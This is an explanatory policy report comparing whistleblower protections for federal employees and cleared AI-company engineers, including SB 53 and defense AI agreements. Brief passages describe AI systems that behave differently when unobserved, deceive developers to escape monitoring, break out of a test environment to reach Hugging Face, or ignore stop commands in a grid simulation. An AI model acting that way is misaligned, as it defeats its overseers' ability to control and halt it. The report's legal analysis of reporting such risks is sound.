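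The House passed its own version by voice vote, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia and Chairman James Comer Pass Bipartisan Bill* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026) contains the same protection for refusals and the same limit on officials, but keeps both intelligence exclusions. The two chambers had to resolve their differences before the bill could go to the President, according to FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*.

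The House took up the Senate's second bill in late November. Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026) lists S. 4631 "as amended" for debate on November 30, but doesn't describe the amendment. If the House substituted its July text, the bill would keep the intelligence exclusions, and the Senate would have to agree to the change. The House postponed the bill on November 30 after an objection that too few members were present, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

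The whistleblower legislation could also pass as part of the annual defense authorization bill. The House passed its fiscal 2027 version of the defense bill by 216 votes to 212, and CHRO Association's *NDAA Buyback Fight Moves to the Senate* forecast a final bill in November or December. News coverage describes the whistleblower legislation as a separate bill, and there is no clear evidence that the defense bill includes it.

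## How federal employees' protections compare

Federal employees have broader rights than contractor employees to report wrongdoing and refuse unlawful orders. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, argued for the contractor whistleblower bill by saying that contractors "deserve the same adequate protections federal employees have", FEDmanager reported. But an engineer at an AI company may be able to take her case to a jury, while a civil servant normally depends on two agencies, the Office of Special Counsel and the Merit Systems Protection Board. The president fired the leaders of both in 2025, and the Board then could not issue final decisions for half a year.

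Suppose the engineer and an Army civil servant test a model together for an Army supply office. Both hold clearances and have signed the SF-312. They find that someone has recorded failed tests as successes. The engineer tells her company's compliance officer, and the civil servant tells his supervisor. A month later, the company moves her to a minor product and the Army moves him to a records office. Neither one's pay changes.

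### The civil servant's rights

Section 2302 of title 5 of the U.S. Code lists things that federal managers may not do to their staff. Paragraph (b)(8) forbids them to punish an employee for disclosing what he reasonably believes is evidence of wrongdoing. It covers much the same subjects as section 4701, from gross mismanagement to specific dangers to public safety. Paragraph (b)(9) protects other conduct. According to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Annual Performance Report for FY 2025* (2026), it covers an employee who:

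- files an appeal, complaint or grievance over whistleblower reprisal
- testifies for a colleague in such a case, or helps in some other way
- cooperates with or gives information to an inspector general, another internal investigative office or the Special Counsel
- refuses to obey an order that would require him to violate a law, rule or regulation

The Office of Special Counsel investigates civil servants' complaints and can seek corrective action on their behalf. It is unrelated to the special counsels who run criminal investigations. The Merit Systems Protection Board works more like a court. Its administrative judges hear cases in regional offices, and up to three Board members review their decisions.

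How an employee can challenge a reprisal depends on what the agency did to him. He can appeal a removal, a demotion or a suspension of more than 14 days directly to the Board and argue there that it was a reprisal. For a milder action, such as the move to the records office, he must complain to the Special Counsel first. If the Special Counsel does not seek corrective action for him, he can bring an individual right of action appeal, in which the Board considers only the reprisal claim. In fiscal 2025, judges dismissed 45 of these appeals because the employees had not gone to the Special Counsel first, though they could file again after doing so.

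Either side can ask the Board members to review a judge's decision, and the employee can then go to a federal appeals court. Balser (2024), in *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)*, notes that the Board can also discipline the officials who retaliated. Section 4701 gives the agency head no comparable power to discipline a contractor's managers.

The table compares the civil servant with an engineer whom section 4701 covers.

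| | Army civil servant | AI company's engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of lawbreaking | Any law, rule or regulation | Must relate to a defense contract or grant |
| Recipients of an unclassified report | No fixed list; can include the press | Seven listed kinds, without the press |
| Refusing an unlawful order | Protected | Not expressly protected |
| Threats of punishment | Covered | Not mentioned |
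| Where the case starts | Special Counsel, or the Board for severe actions | Defense Department inspector general |
| Who decides a continuing dispute | A Board judge, then the Board members | A federal district court |
| Jury | No | Yes, if either side asks and no arbitration agreement prevents it |
| Court's role | Reviews the Board's decision | Considers the case afresh |

### What each may report, and to whom

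The civil servant can report on a wider range of subjects. If he learned that the Army was illegally using the model to search soldiers' private messages, he could report the violation without connecting it to a contract. The engineer would have to show that the violation related to a defense contract or grant, or present it as another subject that section 4701 covers.

He also takes less risk in choosing whom to tell. The Board's example of whistleblowing is an employee who tells his supervisor that an agency practice endangers public health. If the engineer reported only to her team leader, section 4701 might not protect her.

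Paragraph (b)(9) could matter a great deal for AI safety concerns because it protects giving information to an inspector general. As the Board describes that protection, the information doesn't have to fit one of the categories in (b)(8). A report that a model behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved may be too vague to count as a substantial and specific danger, but the civil servant can still rely on (b)(9) if he gives the report to the Army's inspector general. The engineer's list of recipients also includes an inspector general, but her report must still concern a listed subject.

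The widest difference is in protection for disclosures to the press. In *Chambers*, the Federal Circuit protected some of the Park Police chief's remarks to the *Washington Post* because they described a real danger on a particular road. The civil servant could rely on that decision if he told a reporter about a fault that had sent medical supplies to the wrong base, but he would have to be sure that the information was unclassified and that no law specifically prohibited its release. Section 4701 would not protect the engineer if she gave the same reporter the same facts.

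Civil servants may soon be less free to speak. Wagner (2026), in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*, reported in September that the administration was considering drastically expanding agencies' use of nondisclosure agreements. The bill, from Virginia Democrats, would let whistleblowers sue if an agency disciplined them for breaking one.

The First Amendment also gives public employees some protection when the government, as their employer, punishes them for what they say. It does not bind private employers, so an AI company that dismisses an engineer over an interview has not violated her constitutional rights.

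A contractor's rights against the government do not protect its employees from the contractor. A federal judge struck down one of the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk because it was retaliation for the company's views. That ruling gave Anthropic's employees no claim against the company if they publicly disagreed with it.

### Refusing an order

Suppose a manager had told both testers to mark a failed test as passed, and both had refused. If the order would have required the civil servant to break a regulation on test records, paragraph (b)(9) protects his refusal even if he never reported it to anyone. The engineer may have no claim under section 4701 until she makes a report. The civil servant is clearly better protected here, since the engineer might lose her job for refusing before she had found the right official to tell.

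The civil servant's protection was once narrower, with a clause that mentioned only laws. According to a House committee report, the *Follow the Rules Act* would add "rule, or regulation" to that clause. The Board's current description covers laws, rules, and regulations. The addition is useful to anyone who tests equipment, because detailed requirements are more likely to appear in a regulation than in a statute.

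The contractor bill that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) passed in July would narrow but not close this gap, because it protects a refusal only if the law, rule or regulation in question relates to a contract, subcontract, grant or subgrant. Even if the bill becomes law, an engineer who refuses to help with illegal surveillance might have to argue that the surveillance law "related to" her company's contract.

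### Where the engineer is better placed

The engineer's main advantage is that she can leave the administrative system for a new trial in federal district court, where a jury can decide whether the company's explanation is true. The civil servant has to persuade a judge who works for the Merit Systems Protection Board, and the Federal Circuit then reviews the result without holding a new trial. The Board reported that the court affirmed 91 percent of the Board decisions it considered on the merits in fiscal 2025.

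A jury can also award substantial damages. One awarded Bruce Casias, the Raytheon test manager, $1 million even though his pay had not changed. The Board also handles requests for damages, but no jury sets the amount.

Time limits also favor the engineer, who has three years to complain and can wait to see whether a reassignment harms her career. The Board can dismiss a civil servant's appeal as late without considering whether the agency retaliated.

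These advantages have limits. An arbitration agreement may keep the engineer's case from a jury, at least in courts that follow the Fifth Circuit. A lawsuit against a large AI company is expensive, and she can recover her costs only if she wins or settles. Section 4701 also has no procedure to keep her in her old job while the inspector general investigates, so she could spend seven months on the minor product before she could sue.

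### How often civil servants win

Federal employees and contractor employees face the same burden of proof, and employers of both can defend themselves by proving that they would have taken the same action anyway. The Board's figures suggest that this defense succeeds most of the time, even though the law deliberately makes it difficult.

In fiscal 2025, Board judges decided 175 appeals on the merits that included a claim under paragraph (b)(8).

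| Result of the whistleblower claim | Individual right of action appeals | Direct appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Reprisal found | 6 | 0 |
| Agency would have taken the same action | 49 | 25 |
| No protected disclosure | 28 | 15 |
| Disclosure did not contribute | 24 | 10 |
| No personnel action | 7 | 0 |
| Withdrawn or other result | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 118 | 57 |

Judges are supposed to consider the agency's defense only after the employee has proved that the disclosure contributed to the personnel action. If judges followed that order, employees met their burden in about 80 cases, and agencies then won 74 of them. Claims under paragraph (b)(9), which include refusals of unlawful orders, did only slightly better, with judges ordering corrective action on 5 of 99.

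A civil servant's chances of getting some relief are better than 6 in 175, because many disputes end earlier. The parties settled 156 of the 944 appeals with reprisal claims that regional offices closed that year, and the employee gets something from a settlement. The Special Counsel says that agencies often correct a problem or settle during its investigations, so some of the strongest complaints may never reach a judge. A judge can also reverse a dismissal because the agency failed to prove its charges, even if the employee failed to prove reprisal.

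Still, the 74 cases are discouraging for someone with good evidence. Agencies may usually have had sound reasons for what they did, or Board judges may accept agencies' explanations too readily. The totals alone aren't enough to tell which. The jury in Casias's case rejected the same defense, but one verdict is little evidence of how juries generally decide.

A cleared civil servant's reprisal claim may also go undecided because, according to the Board's report, the Board cannot consider a claim when a security clearance determination is at issue. If the Army had suspended the tester's clearance instead of moving him to the records office, he might have had no case before the Board.

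### The Special Counsel and the Board since 2025

In February 2025, President Trump dismissed Special Counsel Hampton Dellinger. Government Executive (2025) reported that the White House's one-sentence email gave no reason, although the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". Jamieson Greer then served as acting Special Counsel. Trump's first choice for a permanent successor, Paul Ingrassia, withdrew amid Senate opposition, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Nominates Baldis to Replace Fired US Special Counsel* (2026).

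The Senate eventually confirmed Charles Baldis, who had advised Greer for more than a year, as Special Counsel. The Office of Special Counsel announced the confirmation on August 7 in *Senate Confirms Charles Baldis as Special Counsel of OSC* (2026). The office had gone about eighteen months without a permanent head. During that time, every civil servant with a milder grievance had to go through an office whose last confirmed leader had lost the job without explanation, though the vacancy does not prove that the office neglected whistleblowers' complaints.

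The Board was in worse condition. Trump fired Cathy Harris, a Democratic member, and from April 10, 2025, Henry Kerner was the only member left, one short of a quorum. The Board's judges kept working, but if either side asked for review of a judge's decision, the case had to wait. An agency that had lost to a whistleblower could therefore postpone a final decision by petitioning for review. About 1,037 cases were waiting at headquarters by the end of September. James Woodruff's arrival restored the quorum on October 28. The Board had also lacked a quorum from 2017 to 2022.

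The Board also received 20,335 initial appeals in fiscal 2025, four times its usual number, mostly because the government had dismissed many probationary employees and cut many jobs. Only 788 of the new appeals included a reprisal claim, but the same judges handled whistleblowers' appeals and everyone else's, and the regional offices closed just 9,050 cases of all kinds that year. Meanwhile, the Board's staff fell from 183 to 163.

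Restoring the quorum did not fully solve the problem. With only two members, the Board cannot decide a case if either one steps aside, and the judge's decision then stands. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026) found that this had happened in about 40 percent of the cases in which workers appealed a judge's decision. Kerner accounted for more than 100 of the recusals, nearly all in whistleblower retaliation cases. He was the Special Counsel before he joined the Board, and he steps aside from any matter that office handled while he led it.

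The law requires civil servants to take most whistleblower complaints to the Special Counsel before they go to the Board, so a former Special Counsel on the Board is likely to have a conflict in those cases. A Board spokesman said that many of the recusals came from the backlog and that the rate would not stay so high.

In fiscal 2025, before the Board lost its quorum, its members decided 112 petitions in cases with reprisal claims and sent 29 back to the judges for more work. A civil servant whose case ends in a recusal loses that roughly one-in-four chance of having it sent back. The employee can still go to the appeals court, but it seldom overturns the Board.

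In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Woodruff as chairman (FEDmanager, *Senate Confirms Key Positions at MSPB, OSC, FLRA, and Other Agencies*) but left the third seat empty. No more than two members can come from the same party, and both current members are Republicans, so the third could not be a Republican. A third member would at least let the Board decide cases when Kerner recuses himself.

Board members also now have less job security. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause. Justice Sonia Sotomayor said in her dissent that the decision "reshapes our government" (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). A member who rules for a whistleblower against a department now has reason to worry about how the White House will react.

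The Board may also lose some of its work. *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals* (Wagner, 2026) reported that the Office of Personnel Management, which sets personnel policy for the government, finalized four rules in July that would move several types of appeal to itself. It is unclear what will happen to a reprisal claim that an employee raises in one of those appeals. Unlike an independent judge, the office has a stake in the government's personnel policy because it writes that policy.

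Some civil servants could lose access to these protections because of their jobs. In March 2026 the Board cleared the way for Trump to fire immigration judges after finding that the judges in the case influenced policy. In June a full federal appeals court agreed to hear a challenge to the administration's "Article II" firings, which rely on the president's constitutional powers (Wagner (2026), in *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). An Army tester who checks a model's outputs has much less influence on policy than an immigration judge, but a senior official who decides whether the Army should deploy the model would have more cause for concern.

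Liz Oyer, a former Justice Department pardon attorney, has already given up on the Board and gone to court instead. The department fired her in 2025 for refusing to recommend that the actor Mel Gibson regain the right to own a gun. In her lawsuit, she argues that the department ignored its own policies when it removed her (Wagner, 2026, *Former pardon atty calls MSPB ‘a dead end,’ sues for reinstatement*).

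None of this directly delays the engineer, who can sue after 210 days even if the inspector general has done nothing. Her colleague started with more rights, but in late 2026 she may well get an independent decision sooner than he does.

### Civil servants at intelligence agencies

NSA employees lack most of the whistleblower rights that federal employees have outside the intelligence agencies. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 excludes intelligence agency employees, so they cannot take an ordinary reprisal case to the Office of Special Counsel and the Merit Systems Protection Board. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections In Brief* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) describes the separate system that developed for them.

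Under a 1998 law, intelligence employees and contractors' staff can report an "urgent concern" to Congress through the agency's inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to pass a credible complaint to the head of the agency, who has 7 days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general fails to report the complaint or reports it inaccurately, the whistleblower can go to the committees directly, but must first tell the inspector general and get instructions for protecting any classified information. The law did not protect whistleblowers from punishment for using this route.

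A 2012 presidential directive protected federal employees against reprisal, and Congress wrote most of it into law in 2014. Employees could report to a supervisor in their chain of command, an inspector general's office or intelligence leaders. The directive did not mention contractors' staff. Section 3234 of title 50 now covers both groups, so the two testers would depend on much the same law. Neither would have the engineer's usual right to a jury trial under section 4701.

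Under the directive, the agency head makes the final decision. The agency's inspector general investigates and recommends a remedy, which the agency head must consider but can reject. The employee can then ask a panel of inspectors general for a review, but the agency head can reject the panel's recommendation too.

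## State law and AI-specific protections for cleared staff

A cleared engineer who works in California for a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic may have a claim under state law even if her report falls outside the federal contractor statutes. Two California statutes protect her whether or not her employer has a defense contract, so they can help when an other transaction agreement leaves her federal rights in doubt. Neither statute authorizes her to disclose classified information.

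### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers employees in every industry. To be protected, an employee must reasonably believe that her information shows a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule, according to CSU Dominguez Hills' *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice for university staff. She can report to a government agency, to anyone with authority over her, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The section therefore protects a report to her team leader, which section 4701 might not. It also protects an employee who refuses to take part in illegal activity, so an engineer who refuses to falsify a test record could rely on it before she has reported anything.

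The section does not protect independent contractors, and it does not cover dangers that break no law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that New York's law is broader on both points.

Section 1102.5 has exceptions for information protected by lawyer-client privilege, physician-patient privilege or trade secrecy (FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*). The exceptions do not mention classified information, but federal secrecy rules still apply to it. The trade secret exception could affect AI staff more often. If an engineer sends unpublished training methods to a state investigator, her employer can argue that section 1102.5 does not protect her. The Defend Trade Secrets Act limits her liability but does not prohibit the company from dismissing her.

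### What SB 53 adds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) regulates the most capable AI models and has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include serious harm from a model, theft of its weights, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring.

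A researcher who tests models for dangerous behavior almost certainly qualifies for protection under SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a broad reading could also cover information security staff, since they guard the model weights. An engineer who only installs the finished model at a military base has a weaker case. Contractors have no protection under SB 53 unless a court treats them as employees, because legislators removed them from the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

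A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk". The risk must be foreseeable and material, and a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
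- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", which could rule out much of what a cleared employee sees. If a model recommends strikes on the wrong buildings and an officer approves each one, the company can argue that the military's use is lawful and that a human is in charge. The employee could answer that the danger comes from the company's defective model, not the government's conduct. No published ruling appears to settle the point.

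A cleared employee may find it easier to report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules than a catastrophic danger, because she does not have to predict casualties. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Employees who are not "covered" under SB 53 can also report these violations under Labor Code section 1102.5. But SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect national security, so a safety report that omits a classified test doesn't necessarily break the law.

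California's remedies are quicker than those in section 4701 because an employee can ask a state court for an injunction without first complaining to an inspector general. The court must consider whether the reprisal would discourage other employees from speaking up, and an appeal does not suspend the injunction. The burden of proof resembles the federal one, and a successful employee can recover legal fees. The state's penalty for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, which the Institute for Law & AI considers too little to deter a large developer, though an employee's own lawsuit could cost the company far more.

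### Who can lawfully receive a classified report

SB 53 lets covered employees report to the state attorney general, including through a whistleblower hotline, but it does not authorize the office or its hotline to receive classified information. Even a state official with a federal clearance would also have to have a need-to-know, and an ordinary telephone line is not secure. The hotline also refers calls to other agencies, so a classified report could spread before anyone recognized that it was classified.

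The company's own reporting channel can also expose classified information to people who aren't authorized to see it. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns, with monthly updates on the investigation. Every quarter, the company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. Some of those directors may have no clearance, and the board may have formally excluded others from classified information. An employee should therefore use the channel only for unclassified facts, unless the company has set up a separate secure version with cleared staff.

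SB 53 also lists "a federal authority" among the recipients of protected disclosures. An inspector general's office with cleared investigators fits that description, so an employee who delivers classified details there by secure means may be protected by state law as well as any applicable federal statute. California's attorney general can pass the unclassified part of a report to the federal government, but must "strongly consider" national security risks first.

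### Reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, can violate the rule, which covers private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC penalized Monolith Resources, a private energy company, over separation agreements that required departing employees to give up whistleblower awards.

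A safety problem falls under the rule only if it also concerns investors, for instance because a company told them a model had passed a test it failed. The SEC enforces the rule, so an employee who suffers reprisal would more likely sue under the Dodd-Frank Act. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC.

The rule's only exception for confidentiality agreements covers those about lawyers' work for clients. It has no exception for classified information, but it doesn't authorize SEC staff to receive it either. On a secret project, there may also be no violation to report. Federal law excuses a company from certain accounting requirements when an agency head, acting under presidential authority, gives it a written directive on a national security matter, so a strange entry in the project's accounts could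 be lawful.

### Federal bills and company promises

Congress has not enacted a whistleblower law specifically for AI. Six senators from both parties, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025, and it went to the Senate health, education, labor and pensions committee. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* showed no further action on the bill as of June 5, 2026.

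The bill would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call the bill the strongest of the current proposals. Their example is an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this might not have been able to name a law the company was breaking. Under SB 53, she would also have had to show that the breakout could lead to a catastrophe.

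Under the bill, an employee could report to Congress, the Justice Department or her boss, and could win reinstatement and double back pay. If the Labor Department did not decide her complaint within 180 days, she could take it to federal court, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*. The summary lists independent contractors and subcontractors among the people the bill would protect. AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, warns that evaluators hired to test models could still be left out.

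The summary also describes a right to share trade secrets with oversight bodies, but no similar right for classified information. Adding national security dangers to the reportable list would help a cleared employee, though these dangers are the most likely to involve evidence she cannot freely share.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. There is no clear evidence that the Senate adopted it. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from the same month, also included whistleblower provisions. It would impose a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

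Two of the draft's backers then introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July. It has no section devoted to whistleblowers. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but would leave generally applicable laws alone, so Section 1102.5 should survive. SB 53's ban on reprisal might survive too, because it does not clearly fall under any of those three subjects, but employees could lose the ability to report violations of SB 53's transparency rules. A coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) objected to trading state AI laws for federal whistleblower rights because workers would have fewer violations to report.

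Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

| Source of protection | Status in early December 2026 | Position on classified information |
|---|---|---|
| Labor Code 1102.5 | Enacted | No express exception; federal secrecy rules still apply |
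| SB 53 | Enacted | No express exception; yields to federal law and some federal contracts |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Binding regulation | No express exception; gives no right to disclose |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending; no committee action found | No right to disclose in the published summary |
| Amendment to the defense bill | Offered in June; adoption unconfirmed | Unclear |
| Company policy | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Cannot waive the SF-312 |

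A company's own policy can go further than the statutes, for example by inviting reports of risks well below SB 53's threshold, but the company can change that policy. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that the law had offered him little protection. SB 53 now bars developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports, but it does not give those employees a right to speak to the press.

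### How secrecy or federal law can end a lawsuit

The state secrets privilege lets the federal government keep evidence out of a civil case if disclosure would endanger national security. The privilege belongs to the government, so an AI company cannot invoke it. The head of the responsible department must claim it formally after personally considering the matter. The government can join a suit between an employee and a private company to claim it.

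Sometimes the court removes the secret evidence and the case continues. The court can dismiss the whole suit if, without that evidence, the employee cannot prove her claim or the company would lose a valid defense. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, dismissed a case against a private contractor because litigating it would risk exposing secrets. It did so even though it assumed that unclassified evidence could support the claims.

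Employees have lost whistleblower cases because of the state secrets privilege. Sibel Edmonds, a contract linguist for the FBI, reported misconduct and security problems in the bureau's translation unit and sued after it ended her contract in 2002. The attorney general claimed the privilege, and a judge dismissed her suit in 2004 before she could prove her case. An appeals court affirmed. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that her allegations were at least a contributing factor in the FBI's decision to end her contract, which is close to what an employee has to prove under SB 53 or section 4701.

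A new right to sue would not necessarily let AI whistleblowers overcome the state secrets privilege. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a surveillance statute had not displaced the privilege, partly because its text did not mention it. If Congress wants whistleblowers to be able to overcome the privilege, it should say so explicitly in the statute.

Federal law can also override the state claim. A California court could not order a company to let an employee send classified files to an uncleared state official. SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and the developer. If a defense contract bars the release of unclassified project information to outsiders, and an engineer gives some to the state attorney general, the company could argue that SB 53 does not protect her. If the restriction is in an other transaction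 agreement, the company would have to argue that the agreement is a contract, although under section 4701 it would want to argue that it is not. The exception also appears not to cover a developer's subcontract with Palantir, because the government is not a party to it.

On some military bases and other federal land, courts generally apply only the state law that existed when the state gave up jurisdiction, unless Congress has allowed later law to apply. An engineer who works full time on such a base in California may therefore be unable to use a recent statute such as SB 53.

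### An engineer who reports the unclassified half

Suppose a cleared engineer on a company's safety team tests its commercial model on simulated power-grid software. In 14 of 200 runs, the model ignores a command to stop and keeps operating the simulated grid. The test is unclassified and has no connection to a government contract, and the company plans to sell the model to electricity companies. The engineer also knows that the same model ignored a stop command on a classified military network.

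She reports the test to California's attorney general and leaves out the military incident. As a safety tester, she is probably a covered employee. SB 53 protects her report if she has reasonable cause to believe that the model could evade control and cause a disaster on the required scale. Her case would be stronger if she explained how a grid failure could hurt more than 50 people, instead of reporting only that the model sometimes disobeys. She also avoids a dispute over the exclusion for lawful federal activity by reporting only on the commercial product.

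Her report is less convincing without the military incident. The attorney general's staff might conclude that the fault appears only in an artificial test, and the company could reply that no commercial customer has seen it. She cannot correct them by hinting at an incident on a military system. She also should not claim that the 14 runs are all the evidence she has, because that would be false and could damage her credibility later. She can attach the test logs, explain how to repeat the test and suggest that the state request an independent test.

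She could give the classified half to the Defense Department's inspector general through a secure channel, along with a copy of the unclassified report. That office could then compare the two incidents. If the existence of her federal complaint is unclassified, she could tell the attorney general that she has made one, without describing it.

A month later, the company moves her to a minor product. She would have to show that her belief was reasonable, using only evidence she can present in court. The 14 runs might be enough, but a judge might find the danger too speculative without the military incident. If she relied on that incident, the government could claim the privilege and the court might dismiss the suit. Her safer course is to base the claim on the unclassified report, the date her managers learned of it and the transfer that followed.

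The company could still bring the secret back into the case by arguing that it moved her because of her conduct on the classified project. If the government blocked the evidence for that defense and the court considered the defense valid, she could lose without a trial, even though she had kept every secret. Unclassified performance reviews from before her report, or a manager's email giving a different reason for the transfer, would help her show that the defense was a pretext.

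## What the AI companies' defense agreements say about cleared staff

The day after OpenAI signed its classified agreement with the Defense Department, it presented its cleared employees as a safeguard on military use of its models. Critics were asking at the time why the department had accepted limits from OpenAI that it had just refused from Anthropic. The safeguard works only if these employees can see how the military uses a model and can do something about misuse. There is little public information on either point, and most of it comes from the companies themselves.

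### OpenAI's promise

OpenAI's statement *Our agreement with the Department of War* (February 28, 2026) lists several protections. OpenAI would run its models only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as drones, and would use its own "safety stack" of filters and controls. Cleared engineers would help the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". (Alignment researchers work on making models do what people intend.) OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

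The statement quotes contract language on weapons and surveillance but none on cleared staff. It does not say how many there are, what "in the loop" means or whether they can halt a use. The phrase would fit both a researcher who reads every suspicious request and one who attends a monthly meeting.

On March 2 OpenAI added two clauses against deliberate domestic surveillance. It also said that the department had "affirmed" that defense intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement. Neither clause contains that assurance, so it could be a term elsewhere in the contract or only an understanding. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the parties had not yet formally signed the new language. OpenAI later told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflected its limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions,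 but that statement did not mention the intelligence agencies.

The assurance also affects employees' legal protection. Section 4701's intelligence exclusion applies to OpenAI's staff only if the company is a contractor or subcontractor of an intelligence agency. If OpenAI signed a contract with the NSA, an engineer posted there would have to rely on the weaker protections of section 3234.

HigherGov, a site that compiles federal contract records, lists a one-year OpenAI agreement from October 2025, worth up to $3.5 million, for "AI platform training" at U.S. Cyber Command, which is headquartered alongside the NSA. The command is not an intelligence community element, so this agreement would not trigger the exclusion by itself. It was an other transaction agreement. Poulson, who covered the award in a newsletter, sees "crumbling public transparency" for agreements of this type.

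OpenAI's undated posting for a personnel security specialist requires candidates to have current SCI access and be able to pass any polygraph a customer asks for. It lists familiarity with Scattered Castles, the intelligence agencies' clearance database, as a plus. Intelligence customers commonly make such demands, but other defense programs use SCI too, so the posting is weak evidence that OpenAI has or plans an intelligence contract.

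The job listing is better evidence of how OpenAI manages its cleared staff. In it, OpenAI describes an Industrial Security team that arranges clearances, briefings and debriefings and guides employees through reportable events. The specialist must notice "potential security concerns" and judge when to involve lawyers, human resources or government security officials. None of the listed duties involves employee complaints about how the government uses a model.

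### The released contract documents

In March, The Intercept (2026) objected that neither OpenAI nor the government would release their contract, which it called "the only proof that matters". The Intercept has since obtained more than 400 pages through a lawsuit, covering the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments.

All four agreements include an information-sharing provision that lets the companies receive test datasets, the department's plans for adopting AI, and the mission briefings described earlier. In return, the companies report on how their models perform and what future ones may do. Google was also to brief the department on adversaries' AI tactics and lead seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to join tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. The companies also agreed to forecast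 the risks of their upcoming models.

Employees who took part would learn a good deal about what the military wanted from AI, but they would not necessarily see a model in use. For example, an engineer can attend a mission briefing without learning what an officer later typed into the system.

OpenAI's February 27 amendment comes closer to its public promise. One clause assigns company engineers to help government staff install and use the system. The Intercept quotes no matching clause for safety researchers, though one could be in the "System Oversight" section, which the government blacked out entirely. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, so the difference proves little.

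The government also removed the descriptions of new deliverables, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. A company could waive its claim to confidentiality, but not the government's claim to secrecy.

The Intercept's accounts quote no clause on clearances, reprisal or prepublication review. The agreements may still contain such clauses in the blacked-out passages or in attachments such as the security classification specification. An employee who wants to know what she may publish therefore has to ask her company's security office.

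Congress has also had trouble getting the terms. On July 6 Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth asking for the full text of the eight agreements announced in May. She asked whether all eight companies had the same terms and whether OpenAI's had changed since February. According to her letter, the department had told Congress little more than that the agreements allowed "lawful operational use" on classified systems. This weakens one of the reporting channels that section 4701 gives employees, because a member of Congress who has never seen the agreement cannot easily judge whether an engineer is describing a breach.

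Proving that a cleared researcher reviewed a request would take access logs, incident reports or testimony. Even a complete contract would not be enough. Lawsuits sometimes make such records public, but they can also produce little evidence. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record for its actions against Anthropic "slim".

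### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

P00003, a released update to OpenAI's 2025 agreement, provides for testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models for national security work that have "minimal refusal rates". The public version of ChatGPT, for example, refused The Intercept's request to rank targets for drone strikes.

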